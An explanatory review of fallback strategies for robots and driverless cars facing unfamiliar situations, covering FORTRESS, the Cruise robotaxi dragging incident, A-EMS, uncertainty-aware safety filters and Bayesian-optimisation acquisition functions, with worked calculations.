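*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (Ganai, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) presents FORTRESS, a system that does its slow processing before the alarm. During normal flight, a model that can interpret images takes about 6 seconds to search for places that fit a description such as "empty flat roofs". Another model takes 4 to 16 seconds to list possible dangers, such as "near human" or "high temperature". FORTRESS stores both results, so after the alarm it needs only about 0.01 seconds to check for danger and 1.3 seconds to plan a route.

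To check a place, FORTRESS turns a description of what is nearby into a list of numbers, e, and compares it with the list e_φ for each danger φ:

d(e, e_φ) = 1 − cos(e, e_φ)

Here cos is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so d is small when their meanings are close. Engineers supply descriptions of safe scenes, and the system sets a limit Δ_φ so that at least a share 1 − α of them are at least that far from the danger. It then avoids any place where d is below Δ_φ. A robot can therefore accept a ladder but keep away from a person on a ladder, even if its records contain no injuries.

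A long list of dangers might leave the drone with nowhere to go, because wrong exclusions add up. With α = 5%, each danger wrongly excludes at most 5% of the safe descriptions, so ten dangers could together exclude up to half of them.

This was not a serious problem in Ganai and colleagues' simulation, in which a drone had to land on a roof. FORTRESS produced safe plans more than 90% of the time, and it failed to find one only when every roof had something unsafe on it. A version of AESOP without the danger check planned routes close to a fire engine and a rooftop party.

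The check was less dependable on a real four-legged robot in a room under construction. It recognised 82% of the unsafe scenes with the best of the three language models in the main comparison. With another model, it recognised 97% in a synthetic dataset about boats but only 59% here. Engineers would have to choose a model before the emergency, without knowing which one will do well in it. FORTRESS also keeps a fixed distance from each danger, and Ganai and colleagues leave moving destinations, such as a gap in the next lane of traffic, to future work.

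### When the fallback does the harm

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over.

Cruise (2024) commissioned an investigation from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and filed the report with California's utilities commission. An engineering firm, Exponent, analysed the technical causes. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two reports into a timeline, of which these are the main points:

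| Seconds from the taxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The pedestrian enters the taxi's lane, 6.6 metres ahead. Braking now would avoid her. |
| −0.25 | The taxi sends commands to brake and steer. |
| 0 | It hits her at 30 km/h. Its software records a side impact. |
| 1.78 | It comes to a stop with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 12 km/h. |
| Within 5 | Remote operators connect to the taxi. |
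| 5.8 | A wheel slips against her legs, and the taxi begins to slow to a stop. |
| 8.8 | It stops for good. |

Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, since a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause a second collision. Here the taxi should have stayed where it was, but its software misclassified the collision and started the wrong fallback. The taxi also had nowhere to pull over to. It was already in the lane next to the kerb, but a location error prevented it from detecting this, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

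Car makers call the goal of such a manoeuvre a "minimal risk condition". Koopman points out that the term only means a stable stop, which may not be the least risky option. The taxi waited a twentieth of a second before moving again, too little time for a remote operator to stop it. Koopman argues that a car that has probably hit a pedestrian and then lost track of her should need an operator's permission to move. Some cars would then block a lane unnecessarily, but that seems much less serious than dragging someone.

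A second fallback limited the harm. The slipping wheel put the taxi into a restricted mode that stopped it. Otherwise, the taxi might have continued for up to 30 metres. The software never recognised that there was a person under the car, but the fallback still worked because the wheel's motion triggered it.

Regulators also need to hear about such failures. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's leaders knew about the dragging by the next morning, but didn't point it out in their first meetings with regulators. Cruise's staff said they had played, or tried to play, the full video. On 24 October, California suspended the company's permit for driverless cars.

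### Stopping on a freeway

Stopping is the most common fallback, and at low speed in an empty street it is usually a good one. On a freeway, it puts the driver behind at risk. At 110 km/h, a driver who needs 2.5 seconds to perceive and react to an unexpected hazard travels 76 metres before braking. If both cars brake equally hard, that driver needs a gap of at least 76 metres to avoid a collision, but a two-second gap is only 61 metres. Many drivers react faster, but they have little warning when a car stops for no visible reason.

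A stopped car can also block others. Koopman notes that Cruise's taxis had obstructed emergency responders before the October crash. Some machines can't simply stop. A drone has to land or keep hovering, which drains its battery, and a legged robot can't stop in the middle of a jump. So before engineers choose "stop" as the fallback, they need to ask how long the agent can safely remain stopped and who else is nearby.

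### Handing over to a person

The last step of the ladder works only if someone is available to help and the agent can wait. In the Cruise crash, the operators connected within seconds, but by then the taxi was dragging the pedestrian. A remote operator is better suited to deciding what a stopped car should do next than to preventing a collision that is a second away.

Operator availability becomes a problem when many agents need help at once. Suppose each of a company's 1,000 taxis asks for help once every ten hours, and each request takes a minute. On average, fewer than two operators are busy. If a power cut makes every taxi ask once every ten minutes, the company needs at least 100 operators. Waymo's confirmation requests piled up similarly during the San Francisco power cut. Tests on one car at a time would not reveal this problem.

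### Counting fallbacks as well as collisions

A robot can avoid causing collisions by never moving, so Zhong and colleagues report how often their robot used a fallback as well as how often it collided. Each figure in the table is a share of 600 simulated episodes.

| Configuration | Task completed | Collision | Stuck | Fallback used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 54% | 18% | 12% | 0% |
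| Policy with shield and ladder | 55% | 4% | 17% | 11% |
| Random choice of action, with shield | 31% | 7% | 22% | 12% |
| Full system with learned ranking | 62% | 3% | 9% | 8% |

Choosing actions at random led to far fewer collisions than using the policy, because the shield removes most of the dangerous actions, but the robot seldom finished its task and often got stuck. With the learned ranking, the collision rate fell only from 4% to 3%, which could be chance, but the robot needed fewer fallbacks and got stuck about half as often.

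How often a fallback runs also affects safety, because each use carries some risk. The detector that responds to every abnormal frame raises 360 false alarms an hour. If each alarm made the car stop, and one stop in 10,000 led to a rear-end collision, the fallback would cause a collision about every 28 hours of driving. The same fallback would be very safe if it ran once a month.

A collision rate also leaves out cases in which a fallback should have started and didn't. The Waymo cars that drove into a freeway construction zone hit nothing, according to the company, so those drives would count as safe by that measure.

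## Can an agent find a new response during the emergency?

When no fallback fits, an agent can try to work out a response during the emergency. In their 2022 conference paper, *A-EMS*, Maguire and colleagues describe an Adaptive Emergency Management System that lets their car search for actions that make what it sees more familiar.

A high reconstruction error suggests that the agent has left the situations its policy can handle, so an action that lowers the error should lead back towards them. Maguire and colleagues give the example of an aircraft that has descended too close to the ground, where disturbed air makes it hard to control. Climbing returns it to the milder conditions it was designed for. The aircraft can discover this by climbing, without a model of the airflow.

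The argument depends on few assumptions beyond these two: a lower error means a more familiar situation, and a more familiar situation is safer. Maguire and colleagues suppose that the emergency has made the agent's models of its surroundings unreliable, along with any list of safe states that engineers drew up beforehand, so A-EMS starts each search from scratch and learns only from the actions it tries.

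### Thirty actions in a second and a half

The first of the two numbers in each action controls acceleration, from full braking at 0 to full throttle at 1, with neither at 0.5. The second controls steering, from full left at 0 to full right at 1. So (0, 0.5) means braking as hard as possible in a straight line, and (0.2, 0.1) means braking at 60% while steering 80% of the way to the left.

Once the detector raises the alarm, A-EMS repeats this loop 30 times:

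1. The car carries out an action.
2. The camera takes a new image, and the autoencoder's copy of it gives a new reconstruction error.
3. A-EMS smooths the recent errors and subtracts the previous smoothed value from the latest one. The result is the *error-rate*.
4. It stores the action with its error-rate, discounts the older results, and updates a Gaussian process that predicts the error-rate of every possible action.
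5. An acquisition function chooses the next action, with more exploration at the start than at the end.

If ẽ_i is the smoothed error after action i, the error-rate is

ė_i = ẽ_i − ẽ_(i−1)

and the aim is to make it as low as possible. Before the first action, the Gaussian process predicts the same result for all of them, so the first choice is arbitrary. It could be full throttle.

The loop attributes each change in the error to the latest action, which is often misleading. A car at 20 km/h covers 27.8 centimetres in one time-step. If it starts to brake firmly, at 6 metres per second squared, it covers 27.0 centimetres instead. The next image is nearly the same either way, so the error-rate depends mostly on the speed resulting from earlier actions. Smoothing adds a further delay. A good action may need several repetitions before its effect shows up, and the search lasts only 30 steps.

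The agent needs around 30 data points according to the preprint, and 30 to 80 according to *A-EMS*. At 20 points a second, collecting them takes 1.5 to 4 seconds, during which a car at a steady 20 km/h travels 8 to 22 metres. A real car would also have to finish each pass through the loop within 50 milliseconds, but Maguire and colleagues don't report how long the computation took.

### Why the search uses the error-rate

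When a car brakes for an obstacle straight ahead, the obstacle keeps growing in the image until the car stops, and the error usually grows with it. An agent searching for the response with the lowest error would therefore judge that braking makes things worse.

For example, suppose the smoothed error is 34. The car coasts for one step and the error rises to 35.2, then it brakes and the error rises to 35.6. Judged by the error, braking was worse, but only because it came later, when the car was closer. Braking was better judged by the error-rate, because the error rose by 0.4 instead of 1.2.

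Maguire and colleagues chose the error-rate because in some emergencies no action lowers the error. If the car can't get round the obstacle, the best it can do is brake hard until the error levels off at a high but stable value. If it can get round, the error falls as the obstacle leaves the view, which makes the error-rate negative, so the search selects swerving over braking.

As a side effect of this choice, the objective rewards a car for slowing down as it approaches something strange, whether or not this leads to a more familiar situation. When the car and everything in front of it stand still, the image stops changing and the error-rate is close to zero, however strange the scene is. The car gets the same score for standing in a quiet street as for standing on a level crossing before the train comes into view. Slowing down is useful when the danger is a parked car, but it makes successful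 runs harder to interpret, because it may explain some of them better than a return to familiar states does.

### Nine obstacles in a simulated town

The nine test scenes were spread over five stretches of road, marked A to E in the table below. Maguire and colleagues compared A-EMS with a car that chose its braking, throttle and steering at random at every step. The table gives the share of runs in which the car avoided a collision.

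| Obstacle (location) | A-EMS, 20 km/h | Random, 20 km/h | A-EMS, 30 km/h | Random, 30 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green car (A) | 80% | 10% | 82% | 5% |
| Garbage container (B) | 65% | 20% | 90% | 25% |
| Motorcycle (B) | 75% | 35% | 75% | 10% |
| Red car (C) | 75% | 50% | 80% | 25% |
| Vending machine (C) | 75% | 25% | 85% | 70% |
| Blue car (D) | 45% | 5% | 55% | 40% |
| Cash machine (D) | 75% | 30% | 70% | 25% |
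| Orange car (E) | 70% | 25% | 25% | 7.5% |
| Street sign (E) | 80% | 15% | 57.5% | 17.5% |
| Average | 71% | 24% | 68.8% | 25% |

A car that took no evasive action always crashed. The results at the two speeds are not directly comparable, because the detector started the response at 20 km/h, while the researchers started it by hand at 30 km/h.

Most of these figures come from 20 runs each, but at 30 km/h the green car had 100 runs and the orange car and street sign had 40 each. With 16 successes in 20 runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 58% to 92%. For the blue car at 20 km/h, with 9 successes in 20, it is about 26% to 66%. These intervals overlap, so most of the differences between obstacles could be chance. Some of the differences between A-EMS and random actions could be too, such as the one for the vending machine at 30 km/h, where they succeeded in 17 and 14 of 20 runs. Over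 all nine obstacles, the gap between A-EMS and random actions is much too large to be chance. At 20 km/h, A-EMS avoided a collision in 128 of 180 runs, and random actions did so in about 43.

Maguire and colleagues found that scenes on curves, which included some at locations D and E, were especially difficult for the car. Swerving towards the outside of a bend, roughly straight on, takes much less steering than turning into it, but the search sometimes steered the car into the bend. Smaller obstacles left more room for error. At 30 km/h on the same stretch of road, the car avoided the street sign in 23 of 40 runs but the orange car in only 10 of 40.

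Choosing a new random action at each step is also a weak baseline. If every steering value is equally likely, the average of 30 of them has a standard deviation of only 0.05 around 0.5, which is straight ahead. The car therefore hardly turns, and its braking and throttle partly cancel out. A-EMS soon settles on similar actions and repeats them, so part of its advantage may come from consistency. A better baseline would be a car that picks one random action and holds it for all 30 steps, which would mean braking the whole time in about half of the runs.

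### What braking alone would have done

Maguire and colleagues did not test the most obvious alternative, which is to brake hard as soon as the alarm sounds. A simple calculation, which is not in their paper, suggests that this would have worked very well. Hard braking on a dry road, at about 0.8 g, stops a car from 20 km/h in roughly 2 metres, and the alarm sounded about 8 metres from the obstacle on average. If the simulated car brakes about as well as a real one, it would have stopped around 6 metres short of the obstacle in a typical run. A-EMS could brake fully at every step, but it had to find out by trial and error that this would work, and it hit the obstacle in 52 of its 180 runs at this speed.

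From 30 km/h the same braking takes about 4.4 metres. Maguire and colleagues don't give the distance at which they triggered those responses, so it is harder to compare them with braking.

They reply that they wanted to test a principle, not build the best obstacle-avoidance system for a car. The principle is that an agent can find safe actions by making its observations less uncertain, even if it doesn't know what the obstacle is or what an obstacle means for a car. They add that engineers could add knowledge about driving to the method.

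This is a fair reply to the complaint that the success rate is too low for a real car, but a braking test is still needed because the principle is most interesting where simple fallbacks fail. The simplest fallback works when a car travelling at 20 km/h meets a stationary obstacle on an otherwise empty road. The comparison with random actions shows that the error rate contains some information about which actions avoid a parked object. Showing that the search is worth having would require a test where stopping is dangerous or useless, as in the aircraft near the ground. The conference paper also demonstrates the method in simulated driving.

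Maguire and colleagues designed A-EMS for emergencies in which existing models are highly unreliable. The nine test scenes were new, but the car's brakes and steering behaved as they always had. A model of how the car moves would therefore have remained accurate, but the search did not use one.

A-EMS also depends on the policy that takes back control after 30 actions. In these tests, that policy drives as if the road were empty. A car that has swerved past the vending machine can carry on, but one that has stopped in front of it would set off again and hit it unless another alarm sounded in time.

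### When the view improves but the danger remains

A search for actions that lower the error can succeed by changing what the camera sees without making the car safer. Suppose the normal error is 26, and a vending machine that fills a fifth of the image raises it to 40. The car turns until the machine fills only a twentieth. If the autoencoder copies the rest of the scene normally, the extra error shrinks from 14 to 3.5, and the total falls to 29.5, below an alarm limit of 35. The machine is as close as before, and the side of the car may still hit it.

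Something like this happened in the simulator. Maguire and colleagues report that the error-rate became negative when the car turned towards the next lane and the obstacle left its view. They describe the car as sidestepping the obstacle, so the error fell during a real escape. But the error would also fall if the car turned too late to clear the obstacle. A robot whose camera can turn separately from its body could lower the error by turning only the camera, without moving away from the obstacle.

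A-EMS assumes that familiar observations mean familiar surroundings, but this does not follow from the sensible assumption that familiar surroundings produce familiar observations. *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning* (2024) relies on the second assumption. It describes a robot that moves misplaced objects back to positions like those in its training data, so that its observations also return to the training distribution and its usual policy can take over.

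Plain surfaces cause a similar problem. *InFeR* (Wang, Loo and Hsu, 2025) reports that, in tests of navigation alarms, detectors based on reconstruction error struggled to notice a blocked path when the scene had few visual features. A blank wall may be easy to reconstruct even when it is right in front of the robot. If so, searching for a low error could lead the robot to drive up to the wall until it fills the image.

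Even when the agent does return to a familiar state, that state may not be safe. If a driverless lorry's brakes fail on a mountain road, its only good option may be a gravel escape lane, which it may never have seen in training. The ordinary road downhill would look much more familiar. Maguire and colleagues' autoencoder was trained on images from normal driving, so it may reconstruct the view poorly when the car leaves the road, even if leaving the road is the easiest way past an obstacle on a bend.

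One remedy is to treat danger and unfamiliarity as separate reasons to avoid a state. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, do this for a robot arm that learns to predict the results of its actions. A classifier gives each predicted state z a safety margin ℓ(z), which is negative for failures that it has learned to recognise, such as a toppled tower of blocks. The system also computes an uncertainty u. It combines the two as

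margin = min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where ε is the highest acceptable uncertainty and κ is a positive scaling factor. The margin is negative if the state looks like a known failure or if the prediction is too uncertain. Familiarity alone can't make a state acceptable. A backup policy takes over when the robot's next action would leave it unable to avoid such states.

Seo and colleagues also found that judging a predicted state by how familiar it looks can hide a danger. In a toy example, a simulated car had to avoid two zones, and its model had no training data on what happens inside one of them. When the model predicted a drive into that zone, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe spot outside, so the final image looked normal. The researchers therefore measure how much several models' predictions differ for a given action in a given state, rather than how familiar the result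 looks. Their system still needs labelled examples of the known failures, so it can miss an unlabelled danger that looks familiar.

### Avoiding uncertainty before acting

Choosing actions by their uncertainty predates A-EMS. Lütjens, Everett and How (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates*, used this approach to steer a simulated vehicle around moving obstacles that stood in for pedestrians. At each step, the vehicle predicts the probability of a collision for each of 11 possible motions. It makes every prediction 100 times, using five neural networks and switching off a different random set of units on each pass. It measures uncertainty by the variance of these predictions.

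The vehicle then chooses the motion with the lowest cost:

cost = λ_v · variance + λ_c · mean collision probability + λ_g · time to goal

By the end of training, the weights were λ_v = 200, λ_c = 25 and λ_g = 2. Suppose one motion has a collision probability of 0.10 with a variance of 0.02, and another has a probability of 0.15 with a variance of 0.001. If they take equally long to reach the goal, the vehicle compares the sums of their weighted variance and collision terms, which are 4 + 2.5 = 6.5 for the first and 0.2 + 3.75 = 3.95 for the second. It chooses the second, which has the lower sum because its collision probability, though higher, is predicted with less uncertainty.

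Unlike A-EMS, this method compares actions before trying any of them, and it counts predicted danger against each action. But it depends on its collision model still being useful in the new situation.

Lütjens and colleagues tested a vehicle that took uncertainty into account with four kinds of faulty observation that were absent from training: added noise, missing readings, hidden positions and hidden speeds. Its average uncertainty rose from 0.36 in familiar conditions to between 0.82 and 2.41, depending on the fault. The vehicle had fewer collisions than one that ignored uncertainty with three of the faults, and about as many when readings went missing at random.

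The method did not detect when the moving obstacles stopped cooperating to avoid collisions, because its uncertainty did not rise significantly. Lütjens and colleagues suggest that the new behaviour may have resembled the training data, since cooperative obstacles also move in straight lines when they are far away. They also suspect that switching off units at random gives overconfident estimates. A vehicle that relied on this uncertainty would not have been more careful around a pedestrian who was not going to step aside.

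Unlike an earlier method, theirs also does not reward the vehicle for slowing down when it is uncertain, because stopping is not always safe. A-EMS has no such protection against unsafe stopping, since stopping brings its error-rate close to zero.

Di Palo and Valpola (2018), in *Improving Model-Based Control and Active Exploration with Reconstruction Uncertainty Optimization*, came closer to the A-EMS objective. They trained an autoencoder to copy short sequences of states and actions, and used its error u as a measure of uncertainty. Their agent plans the sequence of actions that maximises

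Σ (α · reward − β · u)

where α and β set the importance of reward and familiarity. They found that plans with a low u gave more accurate predictions in simulations of a drone, a four-legged robot and an industrial plant.

Di Palo and Valpola then reversed the objective and had the agent seek out a high u to learn about its environment. With the same amount of data, this produced more accurate models than random exploration did. For the industrial plant, the average prediction error fell from 44.8 to 26.2. The agent predicts poorly in unfamiliar states, so it has reason to avoid them when performing a task and to visit them when learning. In Di Palo and Valpola's planner, the reward determines which familiar states are worth reaching. A-EMS has no reward, so it can't distinguish safe familiar states from unsafe ones.

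### Steering robots back to familiar states

Later work has developed the idea of returning to familiar states mostly for robots that learn by copying human demonstrations. A small mistake puts such a robot in a position that no demonstration covered, where it makes a larger one. Returning it to a familiar state early can stop the mistakes from building up.

Reichlin, Marchetti and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Manifold*, estimate how densely the demonstrations cover each position of a robot's gripper. This density, ρ, is like a map of hills, with the highest ground where human operators moved the gripper most often. The recovery action points uphill, and the robot mixes it with the action from its usual policy:

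action = w · policy action + (1 − w) · η∇ρ

Here ∇ρ is the direction in which the density rises fastest, η sets the step size, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that grows with the density. The robot mostly follows its policy in familiar positions and mostly moves toward higher density in unfamiliar ones.

Reichlin and colleagues train a network to turn each camera image into a point on a map, such that moving the gripper 5 centimetres to the left moves the point by the same amount. The uphill direction on the map is then a movement the robot can carry out, so it doesn't need to try actions to find that direction.

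In 20 trials of picking up a small bin and dropping it into a larger one, recovery raised the success rate from 25% to 55%. When the researchers first pushed the gripper in a random direction, recovery raised the rate from 10% to 70%. On a task that involved pushing the bin across the table, success rose only from 20% to 25%, which could easily be chance. The trials in which the researchers pushed the gripper are the most relevant to emergencies, because the disturbance came from outside. But the table and the large bin stayed where they were, and nothing dangerous stood between the gripper and its usual path.

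*Latent Policy Barrier* (Sun and Song, 2025) uses a model that predicts what the robot will see after a given sequence of actions. When the current view is too far from every view in the demonstrations, the system adjusts the planned actions to bring the predicted view closer to the nearest demonstrated one. A real robot arm threaded a belt around two pulleys in 30 of 40 attempts with this correction and 22 of 40 without it.

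In another of their tests, the camera on the robot's wrist started out pointing away from the cup and saucer that the robot had to use. The usual policy kept moving the wrong way until a joint reached its limit. The corrected policy tilted the camera down until both objects came into view, then completed the task. Seeking a more familiar view was the right response here because the robot's only problem was that it couldn't see the objects. The distance to the nearest familiar image also falls when a car turns away from a vending machine, but that may mean the car has lost sight of the danger.

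Sun and Song needed 200 demonstrations and 400 practice runs to train the correction for the belt task, and they say it handles only small, short-term deviations. A-EMS needed an hour of normal driving images and no practice at recovering. But it has to try actions on the real obstacle to learn their effects, which Sun and Song's robot can predict.

An agent can also use a little prior knowledge without a full predictive model. In Wang, Loo and Hsu's system, a four-legged robot determines which part of its image caused the alarm. If the unfamiliar part is on one side, the robot turns toward the other. Otherwise it backs up by replaying its recent actions in reverse. If the view is still unfamiliar after several attempts, the robot stops and asks a person for help.

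They tested this on a real robot with people and other moving obstacles that suddenly appeared close by. The robot detected the obstacle in 18 of 20 trials and recovered in 17 of those 18. With the same alarm but randomly chosen recovery actions, it recovered in 11 of 18. When the actions weren't random, recovery took an average of 2.2 seconds after the alarm. That is quick for a walking robot, but the car had less time than that before it would hit the vending machine.

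Maguire and colleagues also tested their method against random actions, but the random choice here was only among sensible recovery moves, so it was harder to beat. Knowing where the unfamiliar thing is also makes the robot less likely to turn towards it. But when clutter trapped the robot, false signals in the image sometimes led it back into the trap, and it escaped in only 75% of trials.

Being able to ask for help matters when no movement can make the view familiar. In one test, the camera delivered only black images, and the robot correctly gave up and asked for help every time. In the same situation, A-EMS would spend its 30 steps trying combinations of braking and steering that could not fix the camera.

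In *Adapting by Analogy* (2025), a robot that sees something unfamiliar asks a human expert to describe how parts of the scene correspond to things in its training data. It then finds the training images that best match the description and uses the behaviour that goes with them, without having to return to a familiar state. A person has to judge whether the new scene really works like the old one. This guards against misleading resemblances but takes too long for a car 8 metres from an obstacle.

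Most of this research concerns robots that drift away from their demonstrations through their own errors, as *Interactive Diffusion Policy* (2026) points out in a review of such methods. External hazards are harder to handle. If a person reaches into the workspace and a robot arm moves aside, the arm ends up in an unfamiliar position, and the most direct way back to a familiar one may go through the person. *Interactive Diffusion Policy* adapts Sun and Song's method to this problem by training the predictive model on positions recorded while a robot avoids real obstacles. This helps with obstacles for which a tested avoidance system already exists, but engineers would have no such recordings for an unforeseen hazard.

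## How does an acquisition function choose what to try next?

A-EMS chooses each action with an acquisition function, which combines the predicted error-rate and its uncertainty into one score. Many such functions exist, and they can lead to different choices from the same predictions.

Suppose a car has three options and should keep some quantity low, such as its error rate. The lowest value so far is 1.0, from braking.

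| Action | Predicted cost μ | Uncertainty σ |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Brake and steer left | 1.4 | 0.8 |
| Swerve right | 2.0 | 1.5 |

The uncertainty is a standard deviation, so the cost of swerving right has about a two-in-three chance of being between 0.5 and 3.5. Swerving right is probably the worst of the three actions, but it could also be by far the best.

### Confidence bounds

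A confidence-bound rule scores each action by how good it could plausibly be. For a cost, this optimistic score is

score = μ − wσ

and the agent picks the action with the lowest score. The weight w sets how much uncertainty counts in an action's favour.

| Weight w | Brake | Brake left | Swerve right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 2.00 | Brake |
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.80 | Brake left |
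| 1 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.50 | Swerve right |

The choice changes when w is about 0.67 and again when it is about 0.86, so a fairly small change in w switches the car from braking in a straight line to swerving into the next lane. Someone has to set w before the emergency, without knowing how large the uncertainties will be.

Most papers maximise a reward, so they call this rule the *upper confidence bound*, or UCB. When the goal is to minimise a function, the optimistic bound is the lower one. *Efficient Conditioning Why Pseudo Observation Batch Bayesian Optimization Works* (2026) shows that maximising −μ + √β σ is the same as minimising μ − √β σ, where √β corresponds to w.

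Maguire and colleagues give the formula for maximising, μ + √(βσ²), although they want a low error rate. Used as written, it would pick actions that make the error rise quickly. They presumably reversed the sign of the error rate in their software, since their car did far better than one acting at random. Changing only "maximise" to "minimise" would not fix the formula, because uncertainty would then count against an action and the agent would tend to avoid whatever it had not tried.

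### The chance of an improvement and its size

Another approach is to ask how likely an action is to beat the best result so far. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012), in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms*, give the formula for a cost. If f_best is the lowest cost seen so far, then

z = (f_best − μ) / σ

probability of improvement = Φ(z)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. Braking has a 50% chance of beating 1.0, braking left 31% and swerving right 25%, so this rule picks braking. It does so even though braking again would probably lower the cost by very little.

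Yu, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization*, warn that the rule can exploit too much unless it requires a minimum improvement. If the car has to beat 1.0 by at least 0.2, the probabilities are 16%, 23% and 21%, and it brakes left. If it has to beat 1.0 by at least 0.5, they are 1%, 13% and 16%, and it swerves right. The minimum improvement therefore has much the same effect as the weight w, and someone has to choose it too.

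*Expected improvement* takes account of the size of the gain. It averages the amount by which the action beats f_best and counts any worse result as zero:

expected improvement = (f_best − μ) Φ(z) + σ φ(z)

where φ(z) is the height of the standard Gaussian curve at z. For swerving right, z is −0.67, and the formula gives −1.0 × 0.252 + 1.5 × 0.319 = 0.23. Braking left scores 0.16 and braking 0.08, so the car swerves right. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) traces the probability rule to Kushner in 1964 and expected improvement to Močkus and colleagues in 1978.

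Snoek and colleagues preferred expected improvement because it behaved better than the probability rule and, unlike a confidence bound, needed no tuning. They were choosing settings for machine-learning programs, where a bad try wastes some computing time and the user keeps the best setting found. If a car swerved right and suffered a loss of 5, expected improvement would record only a gain of zero and ignore the loss. Snoek and colleagues note that regret, which counts the loss from every try, suits many problems better.

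Expected improvement also assigns some value to repeating an action whose result the agent can already predict well. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization* (2018) describes the *knowledge gradient*, which values a try by how much it should improve the best result the agent predicts from any action. If one try reveals an action's true cost and gives no information about the other two, the knowledge gradient is again 0.16 for braking left and 0.23 for swerving right. It is only 0.002 for braking, because braking already has the lowest predicted cost and the car would prefer another action only if that cost turned out to be above 1.4.

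### Choosing by a random draw

*Thompson sampling* needs no weight. The agent draws one possible cost for each action from the model's distribution and takes the action with the lowest draw. With independent draws, the car would brake about 52% of the time, brake left 26% and swerve right 22%. These are also the model's probabilities that each action is the best. With a Gaussian process, the agent draws a whole curve, so the draws are not independent and similar actions get similar costs.

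Yu and colleagues find the method attractive when many experiments run in parallel, because the random draws spread the experiments out. The randomness is harder to defend for a single car. Identical cars with identical data could respond differently, and more than one in five would choose the action with the worst predicted cost. Engineers would also need many repeated tests to learn what the car tends to do.

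### Optimism and pessimism

Each rule so far can favour an action because its result is uncertain. A pessimistic rule does the opposite and picks the lowest value of

score = μ + wσ

With w = 1, the scores are 1.2 for braking, 2.2 for braking left and 3.5 for swerving right. Braking has the lowest score at any weight because its predicted cost and uncertainty are both the lowest. The simulated vehicle of Lütjens and colleagues was pessimistic in this sense because it added a penalty for uncertainty to the cost of each motion. SafeOpt, a method for safe experiments, uses a pessimistic bound to decide which actions the agent may try at all.

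The optimistic car may learn that swerving right works better than braking, while the pessimistic one never finds out. The value of this knowledge depends on how long the car can use it. Sentenac, Lee and Szepesvari (2025), in *Balancing optimism and pessimism in offline-to-online learning*, study an agent that starts with some earlier data and then acts for a number of rounds. If it has only one round and one option has no data, the optimistic rule picks that option, even when the data include good alternatives. The agent takes the risk of experimenting but has no later round in which to use the result.

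They prove that pessimism has the better guarantees when the run is short compared with the earlier data and those data cover the options unevenly. Optimism has the better guarantees when the run is much longer than the earlier data. Their own method switches between the two with an exploration budget. In slightly simplified form,

budget = G + g + c · (safe rounds so far + rounds left)

G is the amount by which past explorations have beaten a cautious benchmark, and g is the corresponding amount for the next exploration. The agent calculates both from pessimistic estimates of reward, so they can be negative. c is a small allowance added to the budget for each safe round. If the budget is positive, the agent makes the optimistic choice; otherwise, it makes the pessimistic one. Suppose the agent has not explored yet, g is −0.5 and c is 0.05. It then needs at least 11 safe rounds, past or future,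 for the budget to be positive.

The method can also work without knowing how long the run will last. It starts with an estimate of two rounds and doubles the estimate each time the run exceeds it. This would be useful in an emergency, where the agent doesn't know how many steps are left. But pessimism requires some earlier data that the agent can trust, and A-EMS starts each search with none. A car could use its records of ordinary braking, though someone would have to argue that they still applied in the emergency.

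### How many steps a try needs to pay for itself

Expected improvement makes it possible to estimate when the car in the example should stop exploring. Suppose that it has n steps left and that braking always costs 1.0. It may try one other action once. The try reveals that action's true cost, and the car then repeats whichever of the two is cheaper. Compared with braking throughout, the expected saving is

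saving = (n − 1) · expected improvement − (μ − 1.0)

The last term is the expected extra cost of the try itself, which is 0.4 for braking left and 1.0 for swerving right.

| Steps left | Saving from trying left | Saving from trying right | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.40 | −1.00 | Brake |
| 4 | 0.07 | −0.32 | Try braking left |
| 10 | 1.02 | 1.04 | Try swerving right |
| 30 | 4.19 | 5.57 | Try swerving right |

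With three or fewer steps left, neither braking left nor swerving right is worth trying. With four to nine steps left, the car should try braking left, and with ten or more it should try swerving right. The predictions are the same in every row, so an acquisition function that ignores the number of steps left can't make the best choice in all of them.

The calculation favors exploration because it assumes that one step reveals what a steering angle does, which is rarely true, and that no try ends in a crash. If the car needed three steps to learn the cost of swerving right, it would incur the extra cost three times and have two fewer steps in which to benefit, so it would need at least 17 steps to do better than braking.

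### How A-EMS reduces exploration

Maguire and colleagues chose a confidence bound because its parameter β gives direct control over exploration. They require β to start fairly high, never to increase, and to reach its final value by a chosen step, so that the search settles on a response in time to avoid the danger. In their driving tests they used

β(t) = 0.07 − 0.0028t²

where t is the number of time-steps since the response began. This reaches zero at t = 5, and β stays at zero for the rest of the response. At 20 steps per second, exploration bonuses therefore end a quarter of a second in. The uncertainty of an untried action is 0.1, the square root of the starting variance of 0.01, so the bonus for such an action is √β × 0.1.

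| Step t | β | Weight √β | Bonus for an untried action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0700 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| 1 | 0.0672 | 0.26 | 0.026 |
| 2 | 0.0588 | 0.24 | 0.024 |
| 3 | 0.0448 | 0.21 | 0.021 |
| 4 | 0.0252 | 0.16 | 0.016 |
| 5 to 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

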